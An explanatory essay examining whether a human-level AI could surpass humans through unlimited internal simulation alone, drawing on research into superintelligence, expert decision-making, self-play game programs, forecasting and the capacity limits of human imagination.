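# Whether a human-level AI could become superhuman through unlimited internal simulation alone

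## What would it mean for an AI to improve by simulation alone?

In debates about advanced artificial intelligence, the simulation argument is that a machine about as intelligent as a capable person could become more intelligent than any person merely by thinking. It would simulate the results of possible actions any number of times, without observing anything new. (An unrelated argument in philosophy, that we may be living in a computer simulation, has the same name.) No single text started the debate, but parts of the argument appear in writing about superintelligence and in research on programs that learn games by playing against themselves. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a related hope, that AI systems could get past the limits of human-made data by generating their own problems and solutions. The objections are also scattered across different sources, and critics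 do not all object to the same thing.

Supporters of the simulation argument hold that human thinking stops far short of what our knowledge would allow, because people tire, forget and die with most possibilities unexamined. A machine without those limits could keep examining possibilities, learn from what it found, and reach better answers than any human has. Opponents raise the near-limit objection, which is that people already get most of the benefit of imagining, since a capable person soon finds the useful possibilities and is then limited by knowledge rather than time. On this view, more imagining would add little, and a machine, like a person, could get much further only by measuring things in the world.

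The answer matters for catastrophic risk because a system that could surpass human ability by thinking alone might do so before anyone could react. Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that this prospect calls for a very different approach than gradual growth in capabilities over decades.

### Faster, better, or more numerous

A human-level AI does intellectual work about as well as a capable human professional across most fields. "Superhuman" is harder to define because a mind can outdo ours in more than one way. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence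 is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, compares the three forms to the ways one baker can beat another, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

These advantages help with different tasks. The reading group's notes suggest that a person working at ten times normal speed will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side will find it only a little sooner than one. Quality is the hardest of the three to measure. One of Bostrom's examples is animals that never acquire human cognitive abilities, even when people train them intensively. More time would presumably not help them.

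The simulation argument is about the quality of a system's results. A system is superhuman in this sense if it gets better results than the best humans, and one that gets the same results sooner is superhuman only in speed. Hutter (2012) also distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence in *Can Intelligence Explode?* Unlimited simulation directly provides something closer to speed, because a machine that can run any number of simulations before it answers is like a person with unlimited time to think. The dispute is over whether unlimited time would make a thinker wiser.

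A person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any computer program, so with enough time they could compute anything a cleverer machine computes. This makes the line between speed and quality less sharp than Bostrom's labels suggest. But it doesn't show that time alone is enough to become superhuman, because the person needs the program first, and somebody has to come up with it.

Collective intelligence can also be a form of internal simulation, as when many copies of one system argue with each other inside a machine. If the copies instead work in the world and bring back what they observe, that is a different route to superhuman ability.

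### Playing it out in the head

In internal simulation, a system works out what would happen without acting on the outside world or observing it. People do this constantly. Sotala gives the example of a firefighter who has to lift someone out of a difficult spot. The firefighter imagines attaching a rescue harness at one place on the person's body, then at another, and considers whether the lift would put dangerous force on them.

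AI researchers have names for the parts of this process. The firefighter's knowledge of how straps, weights and bodies behave corresponds to a *world model*, the part of a system that predicts what follows from a situation and an action. His sense, from experience, of which attachment to try first corresponds to a *policy*, which is the rule (often a neural network) that a system uses to choose its next action or word. Comparing several imagined attachments before choosing one is *search*. A *verifier* is anything that determines whether an answer is right, such as the rules of a game, a program that checks proofs, or a laboratory test. The firefighter has no verifier in his head, so he can predict that the harness will hold but must attempt the lift to find out.

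Experts do surprisingly little search. *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995) describes a study of fire commanders with about twenty years of experience, who made about 80 percent of their decisions in less than a minute. A commander would think of one option and imagine carrying it out. If it worked, he acted on it. If it didn't, he modified it, and if the modifications failed, he thought of another. He took the first option that would work, which was not necessarily the best.

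A machine with unlimited simulation could try every attachment point, strap and angle before choosing, which the commander has no time to do. The size of that advantage depends on how much better the best option is than the first workable one, and Klein found that an experienced commander's first idea was usually workable. He also looked at 25 decisions that had turned out badly, and lack of experience was by far the most common reason. The evidence is thin, because the cases are few and were labelled as poor in hindsight, but it suggests that what a person knows before they start imagining may matter more than how long they spend on it.

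### What "alone" rules out

"Alone" means that the AI is a closed system, which after a given moment receives no new data or feedback from outside. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) describes a learning agent inside such a system and an observer outside it. The observer scores how well the agent is doing, but the agent never receives the scores. It therefore has to learn from stand-ins for the observer's judgement, such as a reward function or an automated critic installed before the system was closed.

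Improving by simulation alone excludes new observations and experiments, even small ones such as looking something up on the web. It also excludes human feedback, because a person who tells the system that its last answer was poor is telling it something about the world. Developers could train a model to imitate human ratings and include it in the system, which would still be closed to outside input. But Schaul warns that a learner can come to exploit the errors in such a substitute.

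A system limited to internal simulation still keeps everything it has already learned, which for a language model trained on much of the written record is more than any person has read. It may use a proof checker, which needs no information from outside the system. It may also use the results of its simulations to update its own weights, the adjustable numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned. Without such updates, the gain from thinking longer about one question would largely disappear once the question was answered. Training on the results preserves the gain, so the system can quickly find a move that once took a long search. Schaul distinguishes these learned parts of an agent from its fixed parts, such as its hardware and any code that it cannot modify. Redesigning its own code or getting faster chips would not count as improvement by simulation alone.

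Schaul's example of a closed system that improves comes from mathematics. An agent reads and writes mathematical statements and proofs. The system also contains Lean, a proof checker, as well as a collection of theorems and conjectures and an initially empty store of lemmas (intermediate results that later proofs can use). The agent earns one point for each verified new proof of a statement in the collection. Over time it may learn to break theorems into simpler parts and formulate reusable lemmas, and it proves a growing share of the collection. Schaul imagines that the system eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about the prime numbers, without any outside input along the way.

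Schaul says such a process works if the feedback is informative and agrees with what the observer cares about, the agent's self-generated experience is varied enough, and the agent has sufficient capacity and resources. Unlimited simulation helps mainly with resources. It can produce endless experience, but it does not guarantee enough variety or correct poor feedback. Schaul thinks that when feedback and variety are adequate, only resources limit how far the agent can improve. He also says that there is no established way to meet those conditions in general, and that his mathematical example avoids most of the feedback problem.

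Another firefighting story, which Klein recorded and Sotala retells, helps locate the boundary between thinking and observing. A lieutenant's crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire in a one-story house, with little effect. The room was much too hot for a small kitchen fire, and too quiet for a fire that hot. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he had not known about.

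The lieutenant already had the clues, and Sotala suggests that with more time he might have worked out the explanation. A closed system can also draw new conclusions from old observations in this way. But if the lieutenant had been at the station, knowing only that a kitchen was on fire, he could have imagined a hidden basement and many other complications, with no particular reason to believe in the basement.

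### More simulations and better simulations

Under the hypothesis, the AI can run unlimited simulations, but they won't necessarily have high *fidelity*, which is how closely a simulation matches what would really happen.

Suppose a harness fails in 10 percent of real lifts because its stitching is old, but the failure rate is only 2 percent in the firefighter's world model, which was formed on new harnesses. With *n* independent simulated lifts, the random error in the estimated failure rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so running a hundred times as many lifts makes it ten times smaller. But the estimate converges on 2 percent, so the error of eight percentage points from the faulty model remains however many lifts are simulated.

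If the hypothesis included a perfectly accurate simulation, there would be little to argue about, because a system with an exact copy of the world inside it could run any experiment there and read off the result. Some people think something close to this is possible. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* quotes a reader, Isaac King, who argued that the real world, like chess, follows relatively simple deterministic rules, namely the laws of physics. On this view, a machine could simulate the physical world and train on the results.

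The article replies that many simulations also need accurate information about the starting conditions. An AI planning an invasion of Taiwan, for example, would need to know how many troops Taiwan has, where they are, and whether Taiwan has weapons that China does not know about. Such facts do not follow from the laws of physics. Even a machine that could simulate physics at any level of detail would have to get them from somewhere, and a closed system has only the facts it started with.

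### A thousand years in a library

Schaul asks readers to imagine a circle of philosophers who have deliberated without interruption for millennia, and to consider what knowledge they would have produced by now. The answer depends greatly on what they deliberate about. We can instead imagine a Go player, a mathematician and a drug researcher, each locked in a well-stocked library for a thousand years without aging, tiring, forgetting or receiving any news.

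The Go player works in a *rule-complete domain*, a field whose rules are fully known, so a simulation of it is exact however long it runs. Every game she plays against herself is a real game of Go with a real result. As Understanding AI points out, a computer that wins at chess or Go has won the actual game, even if the board exists only as data.

Mathematics and much of programming are *checkable domains*, where one can verify answers without observing the world. The mathematician can be sure of each proof he completes and checks, but he can't be sure of finding the next one, and he may learn little from a failed attempt about how close he came. He also can't use a proof checker to decide which theorems are worth proving. Still, he might well walk out with results that nobody outside has.

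The drug researcher works in an *empirical domain*, where only measurement can settle whether an answer is right. Medicine, engineering and politics are all empirical domains. In her thousand years she can read every paper on the shelves, notice that two old findings together point to a treatment, and discard compounds that known chemistry rules out. But she cannot find out whether a promising new compound damages the liver if nothing in the library implies the answer. She comes out with a list of candidates ranked by promise, and she still needs a trial. The two sides disagree about how much better her list would be than one a good researcher could draw up in a month.

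People can become experts in empirical domains. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions in which experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, test pilots, chess masters and mathematicians are among those who perform well, while stock brokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts are among those who perform badly. Shanteau attributes much of the difference to feedback. A forecaster repeatedly makes the same kind of prediction and soon learns whether it was right, whereas an intelligence analyst may never find out. A forecaster who could no longer observe the weather would lose the daily correction that made her good.

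Most real work mixes these domains. A programmer in the library could check whether a program meets its specification, but not whether customers will like it. A human-level AI is by definition competent across most fields, so becoming unbeatable at Go would not make it superhuman in general. For that, the drug researcher would also have to improve over the thousand years.

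## Why would unlimited simulation take a human-level system past humans?

No single author sets out the whole simulation argument, but its parts fit together as follows:

1. Simulating the results of possible actions leads to better choices among them.
2. People can run only a few simulations, and small ones.
3. A machine could run far more.
4. The machine could train on what it learned by simulating, so that its policy improved.
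5. Therefore the machine would end up with better results than the best people, and not just the same results sooner.

Sotala defends something close to the first three steps, and the fourth comes from research on game-playing programs. But he does not claim that simulation alone would make an AI superhuman, because the AI he has in mind can also look things up. He divides expertise into pattern recognition, which builds accurate models of how things behave, and simulation, which uses those models. He writes that the ability to run large simulations "isn't enough by itself", since the AI also needs accurate patterns to put into them.

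### Does more simulation improve decisions?

In games, researchers can isolate the effect of simulation by changing only the number of simulations. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) did this with Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with a chain of stones. Before each move, the paper's basic program simulated 10,000 games from the current position, gradually concentrating on the moves that had done well, and then played the move it had explored most. With twice as many simulations, the program won 56 percent of its games against the 10,000-simulation version.

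So more simulation helped, without any new information about Hex. It didn't help much, given that the program was doing twice the work.

The human evidence is harder to interpret. Sotala retells a case from Klein about a professor who predicted how the Polish economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. The professor reasoned from inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate, and much of his forecast was right. Less sophisticated experts could name only inflation and unemployment, could not build a simulation, and mostly followed their ideology. The professor did better by simulating, but he also knew about a variable that the others had missed. According to a Klein passage that Sotala quotes in an earlier draft, unemployment rose more slowly than the professor expected, probably because the government was less ruthless about closing unproductive plants than it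 had said it would be. He learned this from what happened in Poland, which a closed system could not have observed.

### Small simulations and large ones

Klein found that people's mental simulations tend to involve no more than about three causal factors and six transitions between states. He suspected that the limit comes from working memory, the small store that holds what we are currently thinking about. Sotala adds that people like explanations compact enough to hold in mind at once, and that nobody can understand the whole design of a modern airplane.

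People do build airplanes, though, with the help of computers. Sotala mentions that computer models can already have thousands or tens of thousands of variables, so an AI with unlimited simulation should be compared with a person using a computer. The AI would still have an advantage, but a smaller one. An aerodynamic model can't be used to predict whether a supplier will go bankrupt, and Sotala expects that flexibly combining models of such different things in one simulation would take considerably more memory and computing power than today's models use.

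"Unlimited simulation" could mean more simulations or bigger ones, and the difference matters because a million simulations with three factors each cannot replace one in which thirty factors affect each other. Sotala points out that human working memory is not like a computer's memory chips. Adding chips to a computer running a simulated human brain would not enlarge the brain's working memory, which may depend on how well the brain separates relevant information from irrelevant. A human-level AI could have the same bottleneck, in which case it could run any number of small simulations but no bigger ones.

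It could get around the problem in ways such as writing down intermediate results and dividing up the work. Sotala imagines an AI with several streams of attention. To predict whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production, one stream might study the kingdom's finances and another the oil price, while a main stream combined the results. Human teams do this too, but every member has to read much of the same material, and they can share what they know only as fast as they can read and write.

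### What the superforecasters show

Sotala's main evidence for the value of better simulation comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Participants estimated the probability of events such as North Korea launching a new multistage missile before May 10, 2014. The best participants were called superforecasters, although they had no special expertise on most of the questions.

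The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is 2(1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.5. At the end of the first year, superforecasters had a score of 0.25 and the other participants 0.37, equivalent to always giving the correct outcome a probability of 65 percent and 57 percent, respectively. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters' score was 0.07, equivalent to 81 percent. Sotala gives no second-year score for the others, so easier questions may explain some of the improvement. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away.

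Sotala credits much of this to the number of possibilities that superforecasters considered. One of them, Bill Flack, had to predict whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. Flack listed the ways it could have got there. Israel or Arafat's Palestinian enemies might have poisoned him, or someone might have contaminated the body after his death to frame Israel. Flack then worked out what would have to be true for each. Sotala suggests that if people can do this well with a handful of possibilities, an AI that could handle many more might do much better.

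But these results do not show the effect of simulation alone. Before he considered any suspects, Flack had to find out whether polonium would still be detectable after several years, and he found the answer in a Swiss team's report. Sotala's longer quotation from Tetlock's book shows that a teammate had posted the link. A closed system could have done the same only if it already had the report.

Teamwork also affected the scores. At the end of the first year, forecasters in teams beat individuals with comparable training by 0.05 to 0.10 points, when the whole gap between superforecasters and the others was 0.12 points. Luck probably contributed too, because the superforecasters were the people who had scored best, but it would not by itself explain how well they did the following year.

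Sotala notes that at least some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so they probably did not consider far more factors than other people. He finds this encouraging for AI because it suggests that better prediction does not require exponentially larger simulations. It is less encouraging for the simulation argument, because if superforecasters weren't simulating much more than other people, their advantage may have come from picking the factors that mattered or from using probabilities carefully (their forecasts became less accurate when rounded to the nearest 5 percent). One superforecaster weighed several considerations about Saudi oil policy and concluded that the answer "felt no-ish, 80%". Sotala doubts that this was a full simulation, in which the factors would have affected each other according to rules that someone could inspect.

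Superforecasters in the project reportedly did about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepted messages and other secret data. If so, better reasoning about public facts helped more than access to secret ones. This comparison comes closer to separating the effect of thinking from that of information, but the figure comes from an unnamed participant quoted in the *Washington Post*, and Sotala warns that the intelligence agencies have neither confirmed nor denied it.

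The contest shows that ordinary forecasters fall well short of what is possible with public information, but not how much better than superforecasters, who are also human, a forecaster could be. For that, Sotala relies on evidence about intelligence in general. He cites a fifty-year study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people, which found that differences in ability still mattered within the top 1 percent of the population. About 7.5 percent of the upper quarter of this group had earned patents, compared with 3.8 percent of the lower quarter. In a group selected at the level of one person in 10,000, 19 percent had earned them.

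He also argues that it would be strange if the benefits of intelligence ran out at the human level. The width of the birth canal, the brain's need for energy and the speed of signals in neurons all constrain our brains, but these constraints are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be. So even if prediction has hard limits, we have no particular reason to think humans are close to them.

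Both arguments concern intelligence as a whole, in people who were free to run experiments and ask questions. They make it likely that intelligence can exceed the human level, but not that simulation alone would take a system past it.

### The loop of search and training

Search plans a strong move from one position but learns nothing that carries over to others, while a neural network can generalize, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains. Anthony and colleagues combined the two in a method called Expert Iteration. Its "apprentice" is a neural network that suggests moves at a glance, and its "expert" is a slow search that uses the network's suggestions. Each round has four steps:

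1. The network plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. In each position, the search simulates many continuations and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen.
3. A new network trains to imitate the search's choices.
4. The search starts again, now guided by the new network.

The network guides the search through a formula that decides which move *a* to simulate next. In a simplified notation, the search picks the move with the highest value of

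*r*/*n* + *c*√(log *N*/*n*) + *w* · *p*/(*n* + 1)

Here *N* is the number of simulations so far from this position, *n* is the number of those that tried move *a*, *r* is their total reward, and *p* is the probability the network assigns to *a*. The constants *c* and *w* set the weight of the last two terms. The first term favors moves that have done well, and the second favors moves that the search has rarely tried. The third favors moves to which the network assigns a high probability, but it shrinks as *n* grows, so simulated results gradually override a mistaken initial estimate.

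The Hex experiments show how much one round of this loop can improve play. The researchers trained a network on about 400,000 positions that the plain search had examined with 10,000 simulations each. Playing without searching, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. When they used the network to guide a new search, that search won 97 percent of its games against the plain one, even though each simulation ran at about half the speed.

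Doubling the simulations had produced a win rate of 56 percent. On the Elo scale that chess players use, 56 percent corresponds to a lead of about 42 points and 97 percent to about 600. If every doubling added another 42 points, plain search would need roughly 20,000 times as many simulations to match the trained program. This is a rough extrapolation, and it leaves out the computation used in training, which took about four billion simulated games. But the program trains only once and benefits at every later move.

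The full method started with no knowledge of Hex strategy and eventually beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program. AlphaZero used the same kind of loop to reach superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes this loop in the context of language models.

Two things limit the gain in each round. The new network can at best be expected to match the search it imitates, so it has little to learn if that search barely improves on the old network. The network may also fail to learn what the search found. Anthony and colleagues mention earlier work on Atari games in which a network still played much worse than the search it imitated, even after training on 800,000 moves.

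People learn through a similar loop. Anthony and colleagues compare the network to intuition and the search to deliberate reasoning, and note that a player's intuition improves with repeated deep study. A machine's advantage would therefore be that it could complete more rounds and keep what it learned, whereas each new generation of human players starts as beginners.

### What unlimited computing supplies

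The loop works in Hex because the rules determine a winner in every simulated game. Schaul's three conditions (good feedback, broad coverage, and enough capacity and resources) help show what happens outside Hex.

Unlimited computing supplies the resources. Schaul thinks this matters a lot, because even fairly simple learning methods have solved problems that once seemed out of reach when given enough experience and computing power. It is less certain that the system would have the capacity, because running more simulations does not enlarge the network that has to learn from them. Schaul notes that the fixed parts of an agent limit its performance.

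Coverage is harder. Schaul points out that even if a critic always ranks the better of two behaviors higher, the agent might never try the better one. Because the agent produces its own training data, the data can also become narrower over time. Wen, Wan and Zhang (2025) likewise warn in *Language Games as the Pathway to Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that current methods of retraining models on data they generate risk getting stuck.

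If simulation were unlimited, brute force would solve some problems. A program could play out every possible game of Hex. It could also generate every possible string of symbols, run each through a proof checker, and eventually find a proof of any statement provable in the checker's formal system. No real computer could do this for an interesting theorem, so any real system needs good judgment about what to try.

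Even unlimited computing does not supply the feedback, so the drug researcher in the library still needed a trial. Schaul observes that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, can use feedback to correct behavior but cannot correct the feedback itself.

He finds none of the usual training signals for language models good enough for a closed system. Human ratings come from outside the system, and a learner can exploit a model that imitates them. Predicting the next word of human text ties the model to real data but does not take it beyond that data.

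Schaul proposes that the system play a great many "language games", which are exchanges in words, such as debates or negotiations, with fixed rules and a score at the end. A reliable score is easier to design for one narrow game than for everything at once. To decide which games are worth playing, Schaul suggests a "meta-critic" that judges each game by whether learning from it did more good than harm. This is easier than scoring every sentence, but the meta-critic's judgments also have to be right. Schaul is optimistic about this approach but offers no experiments.

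Old records can provide some feedback. Sotala describes how chess players study by guessing a grandmaster's next move and then looking it up. A closed system could do the same with any records it already held, by hiding part of them from itself and trying to predict what it hid. That would expose some errors in its world model, but only where the records contain the answer. Sotala says the AI needs external data to check its simulations of how people will behave, and he expects that physics would probably need new experiments.

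### A dog with a thousand years to think

Even where feedback is good, a critic can object that a machine that simulates more is only thinking for longer. Hutter's distinction between a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion allows for this objection. The computer scientist and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge illustrated it in a 1993 essay by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight, which presumably it would not.

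The loop of search and training answers part of the objection, because it turns extra thinking into better judgment. Without searching, the trained Hex network can choose a move about as good as one that used to take 10,000 simulated games. If it played its untrained self and neither side searched, it would win without being any faster. Vinge's dog gets a longer life, but it doesn't compare imagined alternatives, check them and train on the results.

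Human evolution offers some support to the critics. Sotala cites AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that if intelligence depended only on brain size, evolution would have got from chimpanzees to humans much sooner, since brain size responds quickly to selection, so better algorithms must have been part of the change. Sotala finds this encouraging because the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that fairly small improvements may bring large gains in intelligence. But if the algorithms made the difference, a chimpanzee with unlimited time would still think like a chimpanzee, and there might be levels of intelligence above ours that no amount of human-style thinking would reach.

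Unlike a dog or a chimpanzee, a human-level AI can follow a method of thinking that it did not start with, just as people learned to use algebra and computer programming long after their brains had evolved. If a better method exists, the system could in principle write it down step by step and use it. But it would first have to find the method, and unlimited simulation would help with that only if the system could recognize a better method.

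## Is human imagination already near its limit?

People who raise the near-limit objection have at least four different claims in mind:

- The maximum of intelligence may lie close to the human level.
- Human minds can already conceive of anything conceivable.
- People lack accumulated knowledge, not imagination.
- People could run more simulations than they do, but more would add little.

All four suggest that a machine could not get far ahead of us by thinking alone, but each needs different evidence, and one turns out to support the opposite view.

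### A maximum close to us

The technology writer Kevin Kelly raised the possibility that human intelligence is already at its limit in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He saw no evidence for what people tend to believe, that the limit is far above us, as we are above an ant. He asked, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" and added that the limit might also be a short distance beyond us. He thought intelligence is probably finite because temperature, speed, space and time are finite, as far as science knows.

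But a limit can exist and still be very far away. The speed of light is a limit, for example, but it is about a million times the speed of an airliner. We also have some evidence that humans are not at the maximum. Programs have beaten the best human players at chess and Go, so people had clearly not reached the limit in those games. Sotala's argument about the birth canal and other constraints on our brains also counts against a maximum at the human level.

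Kelly asked whether we might be at the maximum but did not claim that we are. He thinks the question is misleading, because intelligence has many dimensions and a mind can be strong in one and weak in another. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly even lists some kinds of mind that might be superior to ours in some way, and one of them is a mind that specializes in scenarios and predictions. That is close to the machine in the simulation argument. He does deny that any single machine will do everything better than we do. (His separate argument that thinking cannot replace experiments doesn't depend on where the maximum lies.)

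In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that it would then become many times more intelligent than we are. He is writing about AI that redesigns itself, which is a different route to superhuman ability, but one of his reasons applies to thinking of any kind. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, the US Food and Drug Administration approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one by the 2000s. Thorstad thinks that AI researchers would run into the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from whoever is working on them.

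A machine that thinks about a fixed body of facts would presumably also reach the easy conclusions first. But unlimited simulation would let it search much longer for the harder ones, and the simulation argument requires much less growth than the hypothesis Thorstad argues against. He writes that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and surpassing the best humans might require no more than that.

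### Anything that can be understood

The physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers". He means that a human mind can in principle understand anything that any other mind could, so no machine could have thoughts permanently beyond us. Deutsch accepts that human speed and memory are limited, but people can extend both with paper and computers.

This resembles the earlier point that a person with a pencil could carry out the steps of any computer program, and it has the same weakness. As Kelly notes, the theory that all computers are equivalent assumes unlimited memory and time, which nobody has. Two systems that could eventually compute the same things may differ greatly in how much they can compute in a week.

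It is also much easier to understand an idea than to come up with it. Go players had not found some of the ideas they later learned from programs, though they were always capable of understanding them. Deutsch's claim is about what people could think, but the near-limit objection depends on what they will actually think of in the time they have.

If anything, Deutsch's claim supports the simulation argument. Vinge's high-speed dog never reaches a human insight because dogs lack something that more time doesn't supply. If Deutsch is right, humans have no such limitation. A human-level AI that was also free of it and had unlimited time and memory could eventually reach any thought, though it would still have to find the good ones.

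### What one generation hands to the next

*Limits to Learning*, an online essay drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, argues that individual humans are hardly more intelligent than chimpanzees, if at all, but that humans constantly imitate each other. When an animal works something out, the discovery is usually lost when it dies, whereas a human child copies what earlier generations learned and can start from there. On this view, counting, writing and rockets come from a long process of trial, error and copying, and almost everything clever that people do is learned from others.

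The essay gives examples of how much intelligent people depend on inherited knowledge. European explorers starved in the Arctic because they did not know how the Inuit built igloos, hunted local animals and made warm clothing. The Romans and their successors used Roman numerals for more than a thousand years, although these are cumbersome for arithmetic and have no zero. Better numerals eventually reached Europe from outside. Einstein drew on Maxwell's equations, Riemann's geometry and the result of the Michelson–Morley experiment, and the author thinks somebody else would have combined them if he had not.

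The essay concludes that data limits every kind of intelligence, including artificial intelligence. It bases this partly on scaling laws, formulas that relate a language model's performance to its size and the amount of data it trained on. The essay interprets size as how much a model thinks and data as how much it has observed. Increasing either one alone brings diminishing returns. The essay asks whether readers would rather have all the research papers of the next fifty years now, or an IQ of 200.

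The author concedes that Go is an exception. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience in days, because playing against itself gave it practically unlimited data. But the author argues that Go can be simulated accurately because humans designed it, and that nobody designed reality in this way.

The argument is strong against a lone genius who starts with nothing. But the AI in the simulation argument starts with much of the written record, the kind of inherited knowledge that the Arctic explorers lacked. The author anticipates this objection and replies that even after a model has absorbed all of human culture, anything new must still come from trial and error.

 

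That doesn't seem to be true of numerals. A Roman with enough time and a wax tablet could have worked out, without observing anything, that a notation with place values and a zero gives correct sums. The author also asks why Einstein never put wheels under his suitcase, and takes this to show how hard it is to find useful new ideas. But Einstein had seen wheels and suitcases, so he was not short of data. People overlooked a good combination of familiar things, which is what a supporter of the simulation argument would expect. Igloos are a harder case. The explorers saw plenty of snow, but they may not have known enough about how packed snow bears weight and holds in heat to design a shelter in their heads.

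Culture therefore contains observations and ideas that somebody could have reached by thinking, and the essay does not separate them. A closed system could add to the ideas but not to the observations. It could also keep all its ideas for later use, which would be a kind of cultural accumulation inside one machine. We can't infer from the scaling laws how far this would go, since they describe how well a model does at its training objective, such as predicting text, and not whether it can discover anything.

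A commenter on the essay objected that some people are far better than others at copying and repurposing ideas, and doubted that just anyone with a university education could have discovered general relativity. The author replied that even John von Neumann, perhaps the most gifted person of his time, made fairly incremental contributions and did not cure his own cancer. The patent figures that Sotala cites support the commenter, although they come from people who could also run experiments.

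### One ball at a time

The remaining claim is that people could simulate more but would gain little from it. Psychologists have measured how much people simulate now, and the amount is less than most of us would guess.

Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman ran nine experiments with a total of 313 people for *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025). Participants watched an animated ball bounce and then vanish. They had to imagine the rest of its movement and judge when it would hit the ground. Their estimates were fairly accurate for one ball but much worse for two balls bouncing at different rhythms.

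The researchers compared the answers with the predictions of two computer models, one that moved both balls together and one that moved only one ball at a time. The one-at-a-time model fitted people's answers better. Balaban and Ullman had expected people to manage three or four balls, according to Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025). Ullman said that imagination does not feel so limited, since he can close his eyes and see a whole tower of blocks falling.

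Several further experiments ruled out simpler explanations. People did much better when both balls stayed visible, which fits earlier findings, summarized in *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits*, that people can usually follow about four visible moving objects. Difficulty in giving two responses did not explain the result. Lack of effort didn't explain it either, because offering people a lot of money didn't help. Participants improved slightly when the two balls moved in tandem, presumably because they could treat them as one object.

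In this task, more simulation would help. Participants had seen everything they needed before the balls vanished, and a simple program could calculate both landing times. So human imagination is close to the limit of what the information allows for one ball, but far from it for two. The experiments don't show how much this limits us in ordinary life, where we can usually keep watching the objects.

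Flaws in human imagination may matter little for everyday purposes. *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* describes people's predictions of how objects move as "nearly optimal for most purposes". Participants in some well-known experiments wrongly expected an object on a curved path to keep curving, but later work attributed such errors to the experimental setup or found that the mistaken expectations serve people well enough in practice. This supports the near-limit objection for tasks like catching a ball, but it is little guide to tasks in which dozens of things affect each other, such as running a hospital.

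It isn't certain that people solve these problems by simulating. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* describes a continuing debate about whether people run a mental model of the physical world or rely on learned shortcuts that are good enough but inflexible. If they mostly use shortcuts, a small capacity for simulation is weaker evidence of how well they predict.

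Still pictures may be easier to imagine than moving ones, but the number people can imagine at once also seems limited. Keogh and Pearson (2017) set out to measure how many mental images people can create and hold at once, a question they said very little research had examined. Researchers writing in Undark describe a test that uses priming, in which an imagined picture influences what a person sees next. The effect disappeared once people had to imagine about three or four things. With more items, their images also became less vivid and less precise. The exact limit remains uncertain. When Atkin, Howard and colleagues (2025) set out to compare the capacity of visual imagery with that of memory in *The relation between the capacities of imagination and visual memory*, they still described the capacity of imagery as unknown.

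### People without mental pictures

Some people cannot form mental pictures at all, a condition called aphantasia. Zeman, Digard and colleagues (2026), in *Rendering aphantasia into the social realm*, note that aphantasia leaves a wide range of abilities intact, including spatial memory and the ability to imagine objects in new positions. This suggests that simulation, such as rotating a shape in one's head, does not depend on pictures.

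Balaban and Ullman explain this by comparing the mind to the software behind a video game. The game's physics engine calculates where everything is and how it will move, and separate graphics software draws it on the screen. They suggest that people with aphantasia have a working physics engine but no graphics. If so, the number of pictures people can hold in mind is a poor measure of how much they can simulate.

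Zeman and colleagues find the comparison useful but doubt that mental pictures serve no purpose. Many people with aphantasia remember their own past as a set of facts, with little sense of reliving it. They tend to be less absorbed by fiction and slower to recognize other people's emotions, and they feel less empathy when somebody merely describes an accident to them. Zeman and colleagues propose that mental pictures mainly help us share experiences and get along. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers stress that there are many exceptions, including successful artists with aphantasia.

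These findings only weakly support the near-limit objection. People can differ enormously in how vividly they imagine and still do about equally well at spatial problems, so a machine would probably gain little from more vivid images. But a person without mental images may run just as many simulations as anyone else, so we can't infer from these findings what would happen if somebody could run a thousand times as many.

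### When people stop simulating

People seem to simulate more when they are less sure of the outcome. Hamrick, Smith and Griffiths (2015) tested this in *Think again?* by asking people whether a ball bouncing in a box would go through a hole. They varied the difficulty by changing the size of the hole and how narrowly the ball went through or missed.

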